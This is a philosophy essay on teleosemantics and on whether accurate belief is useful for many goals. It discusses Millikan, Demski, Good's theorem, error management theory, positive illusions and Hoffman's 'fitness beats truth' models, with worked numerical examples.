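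Millikan (1998), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, describes a convention as a pattern that people copy from one another and whose form is partly arbitrary, because they could have copied a different pattern that worked as well. The pattern for statements starts with the speaker's words and ends with the hearer's belief, so a hearer who believes what she is told completes a convention, though she doesn't decide to. *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* reads Lewis as holding that conventions work because people generally obey them, whereas Millikan's conventions require neither general obedience nor sanctions. For example, wearing white for tennis is conventional in many circles, although nobody there cares whether anyone does it.

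This account easily explains why a liar's sentence is false. The sentence reuses linguistic forms that survived because they produced true beliefs. They could do this only when sentences using them matched the world according to certain rules, and the liar's sentence is false by those rules, whatever he wants it to do. Millikan can also account for the liar's purpose. In one of her examples, someone says "Open the door" only to make the hearer set off a booby trap. The utterance has two opposing functions, one from the history of the words and one from the speaker's intention.

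Her two papers describe the function of statements slightly differently. In one it is to produce true beliefs, and in the other to produce belief in what the speaker says. A successful lie performs the second function but not the first. The first description seems better, because it explains why hearers cooperate.

Origgi and Sperber, in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language* (2000), point out that people also use communication for manipulation, deceit, seduction and displays of wit, all of which affect reproductive success. So it isn't obvious why truth should be the function of statements and deceit only a misuse. Millikan answers that a stabilizing function has to serve hearers as well as speakers, and hearers who gained nothing from believing statements would learn to stop believing them. Amadae (2018) similarly argues that manipulation is possible only by exploiting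 conventions that presume truthful use. This answer works for harmful deceit but less well for flattery, which both speaker and hearer may enjoy. "You haven't aged a day" could survive as a set phrase without ever being true. As with the foolish king, its literal meaning would have to come from how its words are used elsewhere.

Millikan's account seems more basic than Demski's. People can recognize "the sun is green today" as a lie only if they already understand it, so the words can't first get their meaning from people discouraging lies. Demski could reply that understanding and correction develop together gradually. Discouraging lies may also explain why people with conflicting interests tell the truth often enough for Millikan's process to continue. On either account, a sentence can have a meaning that doesn't come from the mind of whoever produced it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language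 models and linguistic intentionality*, applies Millikan's account to text from language models.

### Speaking for effect

Demski takes another worry from the book *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*. A consequentialist agent here is one that chooses every act for its consequences. Speaking is an act, so such an agent seems always to choose words for their effects and never for their accuracy. On Demski's thesis, it would then never mean anything by its words. If everyone were like this, there would apparently be no communal process to give the words a meaning either.

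Demski doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks consequentialist agents can cooperate to pursue goals they share, and that accuracy can be a "robust subgoal in specific circumstances" for an agent that is always pursuing its final goals. He also observes that people are honest much more often than a naive calculation of consequences would suggest. But he would like a more detailed picture of how accuracy becomes a subgoal.

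A speaker can choose words for their effects and also for their accuracy when the effects depend on accuracy. The honest watchman may care only about whether the villagers escape, but they will escape only if the flag matches the river's condition, so he chooses the flag that matches. A cartographer may work only for money and still check every line on the map against the streets.

The word "robust" matters because a speaker can tell the truth without aiming at it. Suppose two car dealers each say, truly, that a car has no rust. One has inspected the car and would have mentioned any rust, because she has found that reliable answers bring customers back. The other says whatever will sell the car, and would have given a different answer only if the buyer had wanted to hear it. Although both want money, only the first has optimized her statement to fit the car.

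A third dealer might be accurate except when she is sure she can get away with a lie. Demski's account doesn't specify how reliably accurate she must be before she counts as meaning what she says. Millikan doesn't need to answer this to explain what the sentence means, because all three dealers use words with the same history.

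## Why accuracy is useful for many different goals

A car dealer who wants customers to come back and a watchman who wants the villagers to escape both need their statements to be accurate. Demski thinks such cases are typical. In the comments under his 2023 post, he called accuracy "a common, instrumentally convergent subgoal", meaning that it is useful for many different final goals.

Demski was replying to Gordon Worley, another forum writer, who was working on a book about the purposes behind truth. Worley agreed. He said that living things have strong incentives to draw accurate maps because such maps help them survive, but only to the extent that they care about things like survival. He suggested that he and Demski differed mainly in scope, since he was describing a large phenomenon and teleosemantics was about one part of it, the way that beliefs are constrained to be useful.

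Demski thought this wasn't quite right, because he meant teleosemantics as a definition of belief and had mentioned usefulness only to explain why beliefs are common. He did think that a process with no goal beyond accuracy would be odd, and that one would want to know how it came to exist.

### A definition and an explanation

The convergence claim is that, for a wide range of final goals, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its states accurately reflect its surroundings. This claim is separate from Demski's definition of belief.

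The definition could be true even if the convergence claim were false. In a world so monotonous that each creature did best by always behaving the same way, accuracy would be useless and beliefs would be rare. This wouldn't refute the definition, because a definition of belief can be correct even if few beliefs exist.

Accurate beliefs could help with almost any goal even if teleosemantics defines belief wrongly. Someone who defines belief by a person's dispositions, as Stalnaker does, can agree that they help. Usefulness alone also doesn't give a thing a function. For example, the thumping of the heart is very useful to doctors, but it is a side effect of pumping and not the heart's function.

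If accuracy helps with many goals, then selection through evolution, learning or deliberate design will often favour a mechanism because it produces accurate states, and the mechanism will then have the function of producing them. This may not happen if no suitable mechanism arises, or if the drawbacks of accuracy outweigh its benefits.

Worley's reading fits the biological theories better than it fits Demski's. On a selected-effects theory, a mechanism can get the function of accuracy from natural selection only if its accuracy was useful to some ancestor, so past usefulness is part of what gives the mechanism its function. But usefulness for a single purpose would be enough, so even these theories don't depend on the convergence claim.

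### Useful to have, worth pursuing

The phrase "instrumentally convergent" comes from discussions of advanced AI. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2014, that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same means. Bostrom's list is self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Cognitive enhancement is close to accuracy, which he doesn't list separately.

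Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds two theses in Bostrom's statement, that these things would be valuable to almost any agent and that it would be rational for almost any agent to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve its mind first.

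The same gap exists for accuracy. A chart of every pothole on the way to the shop might save the milk-deliverer a few seconds, but making it would take all day. One could close the gap by counting only accuracy that has no drawbacks, but in that sense free birthday candles are also useful for any goal, as Gallow notes about a similar definition of power. Some people reply that the drawbacks will be small for a very intelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply relies on an assumption about what the agent wants.

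Gallow also tests the second thesis formally. He imagines an agent, Sia, and treats her desires as drawn at random from all possible desires because we know so little about them. In a single decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When she has more options, or a series of decisions, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to make choices that allow her more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

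Still, the bias towards further choices seems to give accuracy some support. Suppose that Sia must choose between two acts and can first look, without penalty, at a light that is either red or green. If she doesn't look, she has two plans, one for each act. If she looks, she has four, because she can also do the first act on red and the second on green, or the reverse. Random desires are therefore somewhat more likely to favour looking. The effect is weak because many random desires concern the looking itself, and Sia may prefer not to know. The goals of animals and people are mostly about things like food, safety and money, and a much stronger result holds for goals of that kind.

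### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He wanted to explain why a rational agent should collect and use free evidence. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had made a similar argument in a neglected 1931 article.

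Let *s* be the possible states of the world, *a* the available acts, and U(a,s) the value of doing *a* when the state is *s*. An agent who chooses without looking can expect at best

V₀ = max_a Σ_s P(s) U(a,s).

Now suppose that she can first make an observation with possible results *e*. She will then choose the act that is best given the result, so before looking she can expect

V₁ = Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_s P(s|e) U(a,s).

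To compare the two, note that P(s) is the average of the probabilities she might have after looking, so that P(s) = Σ_e P(e) P(s|e). Putting this into the first formula gives

V₀ = max_a Σ_e P(e) Σ_s P(s|e) U(a,s).

The formulas for V₀ and V₁ now differ only in the position of "max". Without the observation, the agent has to choose one act for all the results, whereas with it she can choose a separate act for each. She could still choose the same act every time, so V₁ can't be smaller than V₀. It is larger unless some single act is among the best for every result.

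The theorem concerns what the agent can expect beforehand. True information can still mislead her on a particular occasion. For example, she may learn that a reliable forecast predicts sunshine, leave her umbrella at home, and get caught in the rain.

The proof also assumes that the observation takes no money, time or attention, and that it doesn't change the states or the value of the outcomes, as a spoiler changes the value of watching a film. The agent must expect to revise her probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalization, and then to choose the best act by her present standards. Conditionalization normally requires her to become certain of what she has observed, but Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to uncertain evidence.

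Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that without these assumptions the conclusion is "clearly false". Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian lore that says apparent exceptions always involve a hidden cost of learning. One of Gallow's examples is hard to describe this way. In this example, Sia wants only paperclips. She will soon have the chance to give away one paperclip for nothing in return. Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong predicted whether she would give it away, and gave her 100 paperclips if the prediction was that she would. She can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

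Suppose that Sia always does whatever she would be gladdest to learn she had done, as evidential decision theory recommends. If she hears the prediction, handing over a paperclip is just a loss, so she won't do it. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she ends up with nothing. If she doesn't hear it, handing over a paperclip would be excellent news, because it would mean that she has the 100. She therefore hands it over and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. So it is worth her while to pay for ignorance, even though listening is free. (She would do better still, with 99, if she could listen and hand over the paperclip anyway.)

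The example violates Good's assumptions because the prediction isn't independent of whether she listens. The principle that free information never hurts would be nearly trivial if any such loss meant that the information wasn't free. Animals and people seldom meet infallible predictors, but others often respond to what they know, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases either.

Where its assumptions hold, the theorem applies whatever values the agent places on outcomes. It implies that free information isn't expected to harm any such goal, which is a strong form of one half of the convergence claim. It doesn't show how many goals the information will help, or by how much. Some theorems about world models are supposed to show that a successful agent must contain something like beliefs. This theorem doesn't show that, because it assumes the agent already has probabilities.

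### One cue, three animals

The benefits can vary. For example, suppose a predator is present on 2% of occasions, and a rustling sound occurs on 90% of those occasions and 20% of the others. A prey animal can flee, which always works but carries a loss of 1, or stay, which carries a loss of 100 if the predator is there.

If the animal can't hear the rustling, always staying costs it an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2. Always fleeing costs 1, so that is its best policy. If it can hear the rustling, it can flee only when there is a rustle. There is a rustle in

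0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214

of all cases, so fleeing costs it 0.214 on average. In 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 of all cases the predator comes silently and catches it, which adds 0.2. The total is 0.414, so the cue saves the animal 0.586 per occasion.

A rustle is usually a false alarm, but it is still a useful cue. The probability of a predator is 0.018 / 0.214, or about 8.4%, after a rustle and about 0.25% after silence. The cue helps because fleeing is worthwhile only when this probability is above 1%, which is the case after a rustle but not after silence.

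A scavenger that feeds on the predator's kills wants to find the predator. Finding it is worth 10 and each search costs 0.5. If the scavenger always searched, it would gain 0.02 × 10 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, so without the cue it should never search, and it gains nothing. If it searches only after a rustle, it gains

0.018 × 10 − 0.214 × 0.5 = 0.073.

The same information helps the prey, which runs away from the sound, and the scavenger, which runs towards it. A perfect cue would help both more, cutting the prey's average loss to 0.02 and raising the scavenger's gain to 0.19. Accuracy is instrumentally convergent in the sense that it helps animals with different goals. However, an animal that the predator neither eats nor feeds gains nothing from the cue, however reliable it is.

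Good hearing is useful for fewer goals once it carries a loss of its own. If good ears mean a loss of 0.1 per occasion, they are worth having for the prey but not for the scavenger. Higher stakes don't always make the cue more valuable. If being caught meant a loss of 400, fleeing only after a rustle would have an expected loss of 0.214 + 0.8 = 1.014, which is slightly worse than always fleeing, so the prey would do best to ignore the sound.

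### When tracking beats a fixed response

Peter Godfrey-Smith asked in a 1996 book why minds exist. Anil Seth quotes his answer, the environmental complexity thesis: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". According to a review in *Times Higher Education*, Godfrey-Smith distinguished this question from the question of what makes a brain state about something. His thesis is meant to explain why basic mental capacities exist, and it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how they work. Demski similarly separates his definition of belief from his explanation of why beliefs are common.

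In the chapter *Adaptive plasticity*, Godfrey-Smith considers an organism whose environment can be in several states, where the right response to one is the wrong response to another. Complexity in this sense depends on the organism as well as the environment, because a difference matters only if it requires different behaviour. He first assumes that the reliability of the organism's cues is fixed and that flexibility has no drawbacks. In the next chapter, *The signal detection model*, he instead allows that organisms can shape the reliability of their cues and that flexibility may have drawbacks.

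These costs can be large. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, mention that a blowfly's retina uses 8% of its energy. They compare an animal that uses a cue with one that is always on guard, like a jellyfish that can't detect predators but constantly swims briskly. Using the cue pays if what the animal saves by relaxing when it is safe exceeds what it loses by relaxing when it isn't, by more than the cost of its senses. For the prey in the example above, the difference is

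1 × 0.98 × 0.8 − 99 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.586,

which is the same figure as before. (The 99 is the cost of being caught less the cost of fleeing.)

Turner and colleagues call an environment complex to the extent that needless flight and failure to flee are equally harmful overall, and regular to the extent that one does more harm than the other. In their model, even animals with poor sensors can gain from using a cue in a complex environment. In a moderately regular one, animals can still gain if they flee readily enough to make up for what their sensors miss. So complexity favours tracking, as Godfrey-Smith proposed, but some regularity doesn't prevent it.

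Sober (1994), in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, asks a similar question about belief itself. Suppose an organism sees a tiger and must decide whether the tiger is dangerous. A learner bases its belief on something it experiences, such as whether the tiger is wagging its tail, while a prejudiced organism believes that tigers are dangerous whatever it experiences.

Which organism does better depends on how varied tigers are, how reliably their tails indicate danger, and how bad each mistake is. Suppose, using invented figures, that judging by the tail is right 80% of the time, whether or not the tiger is dangerous, and that both mistakes are equally bad. If half of all tigers are dangerous, the prejudiced organism is wrong 50% of the time and the learner 20%. If 90% are dangerous, the learner is still wrong 20% of the time, but the prejudiced organism is wrong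 only 10% of the time.

This doesn't conflict with Good's theorem, because Sober's learner has to believe whatever the tail indicates, while Good's agent can look at the tail and decide that the evidence is too weak to act on. When nine tigers in ten are dangerous, a reassuring tail only lowers the probability of danger from 90% to about 69%, so Good's agent would keep away regardless. The example also shows that beliefs can be more accurate without tracking the evidence. The prejudiced organism ignores the tail but has the more accurate beliefs, because tigers vary so little.

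There is some evidence that organisms in more complex environments track more things. Lyon reports in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists take the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome to indicate how complex its surroundings are. She thinks this broadly supports Godfrey-Smith, but warns that the number of proteins isn't always a reliable guide to how complex a bacterium's behaviour is.

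A single cue tied to a single response, as in the prey animal, is hardly more than a reflex. The Brains Blog's *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* suggests why a creature might do better with states that stand for conditions in the world. Suppose an animal can detect a predator by any of ten sights, sounds and smells, and the best response depends on whether it is resting, feeding or guarding young. A purely reflexive animal needs thirty rules, one for each combination. An animal that first combines the ten signs into one state, roughly *predator nearby*, needs ten rules to form the state and three to use it. The state also remains useful when the animal's needs change, and this is presumably when accuracy becomes valuable apart from any one response. The mechanism that produces the state has drawbacks, so reflexes may still be better for a creature with few needs.

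### Whether usefulness gives reasons to believe

Epistemic instrumentalists also appeal to the usefulness of accuracy. They hold that people have reason to follow epistemic norms, such as believing in proportion to one's evidence, because doing so is useful. This is a claim about what people have reason to do, whereas the norms of function in teleosemantics only describe what counts as failure.

Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that instrumentalism provides too few reasons. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses a standard example. Max missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch the repeat tonight. Until then, he badly wants not to know whether a certain character dies. A colleague who thinks he has seen the episode shouts that she was right and the character died. Believing her doesn't seem to serve any of Max's goals. Yet most philosophers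 judge that he has a reason to believe her, because he has good evidence that what she says is true.

Many instrumentalists have responded by looking for a goal that everyone shares, or for a way that following the norms promotes every goal. Willoughby thinks this is a mistake. He appeals instead to what he calls an embedded goal, which is something that promotes a wide variety of a person's other goals, whether or not they have ever thought about it. Health is an example, since it helps with careers, friendships and dancing. Likewise, a child who wants to win his first game of chess has the embedded goal of castling, even if he doesn't know that castling exists.

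On this view, following the epistemic norms is among the most deeply embedded goals. It helps people do things as different as finding coffee and planning careers. A fact that is useless today may matter later, as when a quiz show offers a million dollars for naming the state beverage of Delaware. Forming beliefs carefully about small matters is also practice for large ones. People want others to trust them, and they make others uncomfortable if they deny what is plainly in front of them. Some also belong to groups, such as a scientific community, that are trying to find things out. Max has several of these reasons. For example, his colleague would probably feel insulted if he refused to believe her.

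Kelly objected that people don't generally have the goal of believing the truth. Willoughby can agree that few people have it explicitly. But Gallow's distinction is relevant here, because an embedded goal is a fact about what would help, which isn't always worth the effort. Willoughby answers that following the norms typically takes little effort. For example, a reader would find it harder to believe that they weren't reading than that they were. This answer is convincing for evidence people already have, but less so for evidence they would have to look for. Also, a false belief would sometimes help more than a true one.

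He extends the claim to aliens, provided that they have varied goals and act on beliefs, and even to coral, which he thinks has something like an interest in accurate representations. The claim about aliens is plausible enough. Whether coral would benefit depends on whether it could act differently because of the information, as in the example of the three animals and the rustling.

Kelly's supporters can change the example so that Max's only goal in life is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no epistemic reason to believe his colleague, and that he is neither epistemically rational nor irrational if he doesn't. He suggests that people judge otherwise because they apply a rule of thumb that works for almost everyone, but Max is very unlike any actual person. He adds that his opponents have to believe in the suspicious coincidence that people learned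 to value epistemic norms because they are useful, and that the norms also happen to be valuable for an unrelated reason.

The charge of coincidence has less force against someone who appeals to function. If human belief-forming mechanisms have the function of producing accurate beliefs because such beliefs were useful to earlier people, the standard of accuracy and its usefulness have a common origin. If Max's mechanisms share that history, his false belief that the character survived is a failure to fulfill their function, even though he would gain nothing by correcting it. This may explain part of the feeling that something is wrong with his belief, but it doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because it doesn't give Max a reason to change his mind.

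## When inaccuracy pays

The prey animal in the example of the rustling predator does best to flee whenever it hears a rustle, even though about 92% of rustles are false alarms. An animal that never fled would make the wrong choice only when a predator was there, on 2% of occasions. The animal that flees at every rustle is wrong on

0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.198,

or almost 20%, of occasions. It makes about ten times as many mistakes as the animal that never flees, but on average it loses only about a fifth as much, because needless flight costs little and a missed predator costs a great deal.

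If an animal's fleeing expresses a belief that a predator is near, most of these beliefs are false, but the animal is better off with them. Several philosophers and psychologists have used cases like this to argue that natural selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. Anyone who holds that accuracy helps with a wide range of goals has to answer this argument.

### Caution in belief and caution in action

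Stephen Stich argued in 1990 that the most accurate system for forming beliefs need not be the best one for survival. He imagined an animal that eats many kinds of food, some of them poisonous. If it wrongly believes that a food is poisonous, it misses a meal, but if it wrongly believes that a food is safe, it may die. A system that raises many false alarms about poison may therefore be better for the animal than one that makes fewer mistakes overall.

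Martie Haselton, David Buss and Daniel Nettle developed this idea into error management theory. It predicts that where one kind of error has regularly harmed reproduction more than the opposite error, minds will be biased towards the less harmful one. *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) lists some findings that seem to fit. Men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, and women tend to underestimate men's willingness to commit. People also expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does.

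McKay and Dennett object that cautious behaviour isn't good evidence of a false belief. People look before they cross a road even when they are almost sure it is empty. They don't believe a car is coming, only that one might be. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they would bet that none was, because in that bet the two mistakes would be equally bad. So their caution may come from a low threshold for acting, not from a false belief.

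The prey's threshold for fleeing is a 1% probability of a predator, and a rustle raises that probability to about 8.4%. An animal that estimated this correctly would flee without needing to believe that a predator was there.

An exaggerated estimate would also make the animal flee, but it could harm the animal in other decisions. Suppose the animal is sometimes guarding its young, and fleeing then means a loss of 20. With a probability of 8.4%, staying has an expected loss of 8.4, so the animal should stay. If its mechanism for detecting predators raised every estimate to 50%, staying would seem to have an expected loss of 50, and the animal would abandon its young. An accurate estimate, with a separate threshold for each situation, gives the right answer in both.

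A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal whose senses register a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. The animal runs sooner and is more likely to survive. It could get the same benefit by registering the distance correctly and running at 30 feet. But selection can act only on mechanisms that exist, and a distorted sense of distance might arise before an adjustable threshold does. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic errors in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. Selection can therefore produce caution without false beliefs, but it may still sometimes favor them.

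If a very simple animal uses an inner state only to trigger flight, a low threshold for fleeing and an exaggerated estimate of danger may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. They are distinct when the same estimate guides several kinds of behaviour.

### Success without truth

Stich's more general point is that selection favours true beliefs only when they contribute to reproductive success. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, replies that one could say the same about digesting food or pumping blood. Selection favoured stomachs only because digestion helped animals to reproduce, but the function of stomachs is still to digest food. She adds that a barnacle may sweep its foot through the water a hundred and ten times before it catches anything, but the useless sweeps have no function. Similarly, a system for acquiring knowledge might produce many false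 beliefs without having the function of producing any.

Alvin Plantinga drew a much more radical conclusion. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) he imagined a prehistoric man, Paul, who needs to avoid tigers. Paul might run away because he believes that tigers are dangerous and wants to live. Or he might like the idea of being eaten, believe that this tiger is unlikely to eat him, and run off to look for one that will. He escapes either way, so selection seems unable to favour the true belief over the false one. Plantinga argued that if evolution is unguided and there is no God, the probability that human minds are reliable is low, or at least impossible to estimate. Someone who accepts this has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including the belief that evolution is unguided.

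Paul's strange combination of belief and desire works only while nothing else changes. If he came to think that a second tiger looked hungrier, he would walk towards it. He would also need a different mistake to keep him away from cliffs, and another to make him eat. A man with ordinary desires and mostly true beliefs can deal with new combinations of tigers, cliffs and food without a special arrangement for each. Selection is therefore unlikely to produce creatures like Paul, though this doesn't prove that the ordinary man's beliefs about remote matters, such as the existence of God, are reliable.

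A teleosemanticist can object to Plantinga's story, in which people avoid a tiger because they wish to be eaten and believe this tiger won't eat them. On Papineau's account, two states can't have those contents if they evolved because they kept people away from tigers that would have eaten them. Plantinga assigns the contents first and then asks whether their inaccuracy would affect selection. This objection may be too quick, since it seems to make any useful state true.

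### Malfunction and design

McKay and Dennett asked whether evolution ever produces false beliefs that are useful in themselves. They call any false belief a misbelief, and first distinguish misbeliefs produced by a broken mechanism from those produced by a working one. A watch that loses ten seconds a day is faulty if its maker promised better, but a toaster isn't faulty for being unable to tell the time. Evolved mechanisms have no maker's promise to be judged against, so McKay and Dennett use Millikan's account of function instead. On that account, short sight is a malfunction of part of the visual system, but seeing a straight stick as bent in water is not, because the visual system never evolved to correct for refraction.

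The bent stick is a limitation that evolution has tolerated. McKay and Dennett were looking for errors that evolution has designed, in the sense that selection favoured the mechanism for producing them. They set three conditions:

1. The error must have been useful systematically. Stich described a man who catches a plane because he is right about its departure time, and dies when it crashes, but this is only bad luck.
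2. It must be a belief, and not just a cautious policy or an automatic reaction. Someone who trembles on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon doesn't believe that they are in danger.
3. The false belief must itself be useful, and not just an unwanted product of a useful bias. A smoke detector that gives too many alarms is better than one that misses fires, but each false alarm is still a nuisance.

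The errors that error management theory describes mostly fail the second or third condition. Delusions come closer to meeting the conditions. A musician paralysed in a car accident became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, and his doctor thought that this delusion protected him from despair. McKay and Dennett compare such cases with a shear pin, a part of a boat's engine designed to break to save more expensive parts. Some component that normally keeps wishes from influencing beliefs may similarly be designed to break under extreme stress. But they point out that relief from despair doesn't necessarily lead to more surviving descendants, and this patient also had severe head injuries, so the breakage may not have been by design.

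McKay and Dennett also consider the theory that belief in watchful gods evolved because it stopped people from cheating when they might be caught. In one experiment, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "God" and "prophet" gave more money to a stranger. However, words such as "civic" and "police" had a comparable effect, so the result may have nothing to do with gods. In another experiment, students who heard that a ghost had been noticed in the testing room cheated less, but the researchers hadn't recorded whether the students believed in ghosts. McKay and Dennett find no strong evidence that the beliefs themselves cause people to give more or cheat less.

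Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. McKay and Dennett know of no direct evidence for this, and mention a preliminary study in which people who scored high on self-deception were, if anything, trusted less. They have a different reason for rejecting the placebo effect as a case of adaptive false belief. On Nicholas Humphrey's account, the body holds back defences that drain its resources until there are signs of safety, such as the presence of someone who can help. In the past these signs were mostly reliable, so a sham pill exploits a mechanism that evolved to respond to accurate signs.

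### Positive illusions

The only remaining candidate is what psychologists call positive illusions, the tendency of people to think too highly of themselves, their prospects and those they love. In one study, 95% of participants rated their partners as more intelligent, attractive, warm and funny than the average partner. In another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs help keep couples together and parents attentive while children are young.

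These percentages are weaker evidence of error than they look. Most people can be better than the mean if a few are much worse. Although 95% of people can't be better than the median by a single standard, they may be using different standards. If people choose partners whose humour they like, each may be right that their own partner is funnier than most, as they understand "funny".

The evidence about health is more striking. In the late 1980s, when few AIDS patients lived long, one study followed gay men who had been diagnosed about a year earlier. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and self-reported health. But the men may have sensed a decline that these measures missed, in which case approaching death caused the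 realism rather than the reverse. Also, living nine months longer with a fatal disease is weak evidence about reproduction, and so about what selection would favour.

Several commentators were unconvinced. Millikan observes that a terminally ill person who lived longer might once have left fewer surviving relatives, by using up the family's resources. She also asks why, if people try harder when they overrate their chances, evolution didn't just give them stronger motivation. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggests that positive illusions may be a by-product of general habits of thought, such as remembering evidence that fits what one already believes. People show the same habits when they argue about capital punishment or guess arbitrary rules, neither of which involves flattering themselves. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also think the case for positive illusions is weak, but they believe that successful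 belief systems rely heavily on other kinds of misbelief.

McKay and Dennett, in their reply, *Evolving beliefs*, called their own claim "somewhat tentative", which seems right. The studies they cite make it plausible that some inflated beliefs are useful, but not that selection favoured a mechanism for producing them. Even if it did, the beliefs' falsity would not explain their usefulness. A father's high opinion of his daughter encourages him to look after her whether or not she is remarkable. McKay and Dennett therefore expect mechanisms that produce certain beliefs regardless of the evidence, rather than mechanisms for producing false ones. A state with such a function may or may not count as a belief on Demski's definition, but that doesn't affect its usefulness.

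### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that perception is usually inaccurate. In his interface theory of perception, what we perceive is like the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide what goes on inside the machine. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017), which Hoffman co-wrote, supports this theory with a theorem about two strategies for choosing between territories.

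Each territory has a state *w*, such as the amount of water it contains. The animal can't observe *w* directly, but it has a sensory state *x* that depends on *w*. A payoff function *f* gives the value to the animal, f(w), of each amount of water. The animal could in principle use *x* and its knowledge of how common each amount is to calculate P(w|x), the probability of each amount given what it senses.

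- The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable *w* for each territory, and chooses the territory for which f(w) is highest.
- The "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff Σ_w P(w|x) f(w) for each territory, and chooses the highest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal can go to a place with reeds or a place with moss.

| Sign | Most probable amount of water | Other possible amounts | Average payoff |
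|---|---|---|---|
| Reeds | ideal (40%), worth 10 | dry (30%), worth 0; flooded (30%), worth 0 | 4 |
| Moss | rather low (40%), worth 5 | slightly low (30%), worth 7; slightly high (30%), worth 7 | 6.2 |

The Truth strategy chooses the reeds because their most probable amount of water is worth 10, while the moss's is worth only 5. It gets 4 on average. The Fitness-only strategy chooses the moss and gets 6.2 on average.

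In this example the best amount of water is somewhere in the middle. Prakash and colleagues expect most payoff functions to have a peak like this, since an animal can die of thirst or drown, and too much salt is as bad as too little. They add that functions that only rise or only fall make up a tiny fraction of all possible functions, so one chosen at random would probably do neither. This second argument is mathematically correct but weaker than the first, because payoff functions in nature aren't chosen at random.

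The later version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) concludes that if perception involves inferring the state of the world, a strategy that aims only at the highest expected payoff does better than one that first estimates the true state. In Prakash and colleagues' evolutionary model, two strategies compete for territories, and each spreads according to its payoffs. If one never does worse than the other against either kind of opponent, and sometimes does better, it eventually takes over the population. The 2017 version reports that the pressure against accurate perception grows as the world or the perceptual system becomes more complex.

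It isn't surprising that Fitness-only wins, because no strategy with the same senses can have a higher expected payoff than one that always chooses the highest expected payoff. But the losing strategy, Truth, doesn't seem to be a fair picture of accuracy. After a rustle, the most probable state is that there is no predator, so an animal using Truth would stay where it was and sometimes be eaten, whereas an animal with accurate probabilities would run. Truth loses because it uses only the most probable state, and it can lose this way even when the payoff function has no peak.

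The winning strategy, as Prakash and colleagues define it, also uses the probabilities of the states of the world. An animal that calculated its payoffs this way would have to represent the world fairly well. They could reply that the animal needn't calculate anything, since selection could give it a liking for moss, which would be enough if it only ever wanted one thing from moss.

### One percept, several needs

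A different model from Hoffman's group makes a stronger case, because it compares ways of perceiving rather than ways of using what one perceives. *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez 2019) gives a numerical version of it. An animal sees a feature of a fruit, such as its colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its visual system sorts the colours into four signals, ranked from lowest to highest, and the animal chooses the fruit with the highest signal out of three. The modellers call a way of sorting "realist" if a higher signal always means a higher position on the scale, and an "interface" if it ignores the order of the scale.

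When the value of the fruit rises steadily with its position on the scale, the best sorting is realist, with an average payoff of 0.7362. But bananas go from green to yellow to black and are best in the middle. With a bell-shaped payoff centred on 0.5, the best realist sorting averages only 0.4791, because it has to give black bananas a signal at least as high as yellow ones. The best interface averages 0.6747. It gives the top signal to colours near the middle and each lower signal to two bands of colour, one on either side.

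Martínez argues that this result depends on the animal having only one source of information and one use for it. He describes another model, based on a decision that certain bark beetles face, in which each of two responses is best in a different context. The visual system has no information about the context, so it can't determine which response would be more useful. It does best by sending an informative signal about the world and leaving the choice to a later stage that has more information. He expects real animals to be in this position most of the time, because they combine sight with other senses and with memory.

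A smaller example, with invented figures, shows how the advantage can shift between an interface and a realist system. An animal comes across pools of four equally common depths, 1 to 4, and its visual system can send only two signals. The animal needs to tell whether a pool suits what it wants to do. Pools of depth 2 and 3 are good for drinking, 1 and 2 are safe to wade through, and 3 and 4 are deep enough for swimming. An interface might use one signal for depths 2 and 3 and the other for 1 and 4. A realist system would use one for 1 and 2 and the other for 3 and 4.

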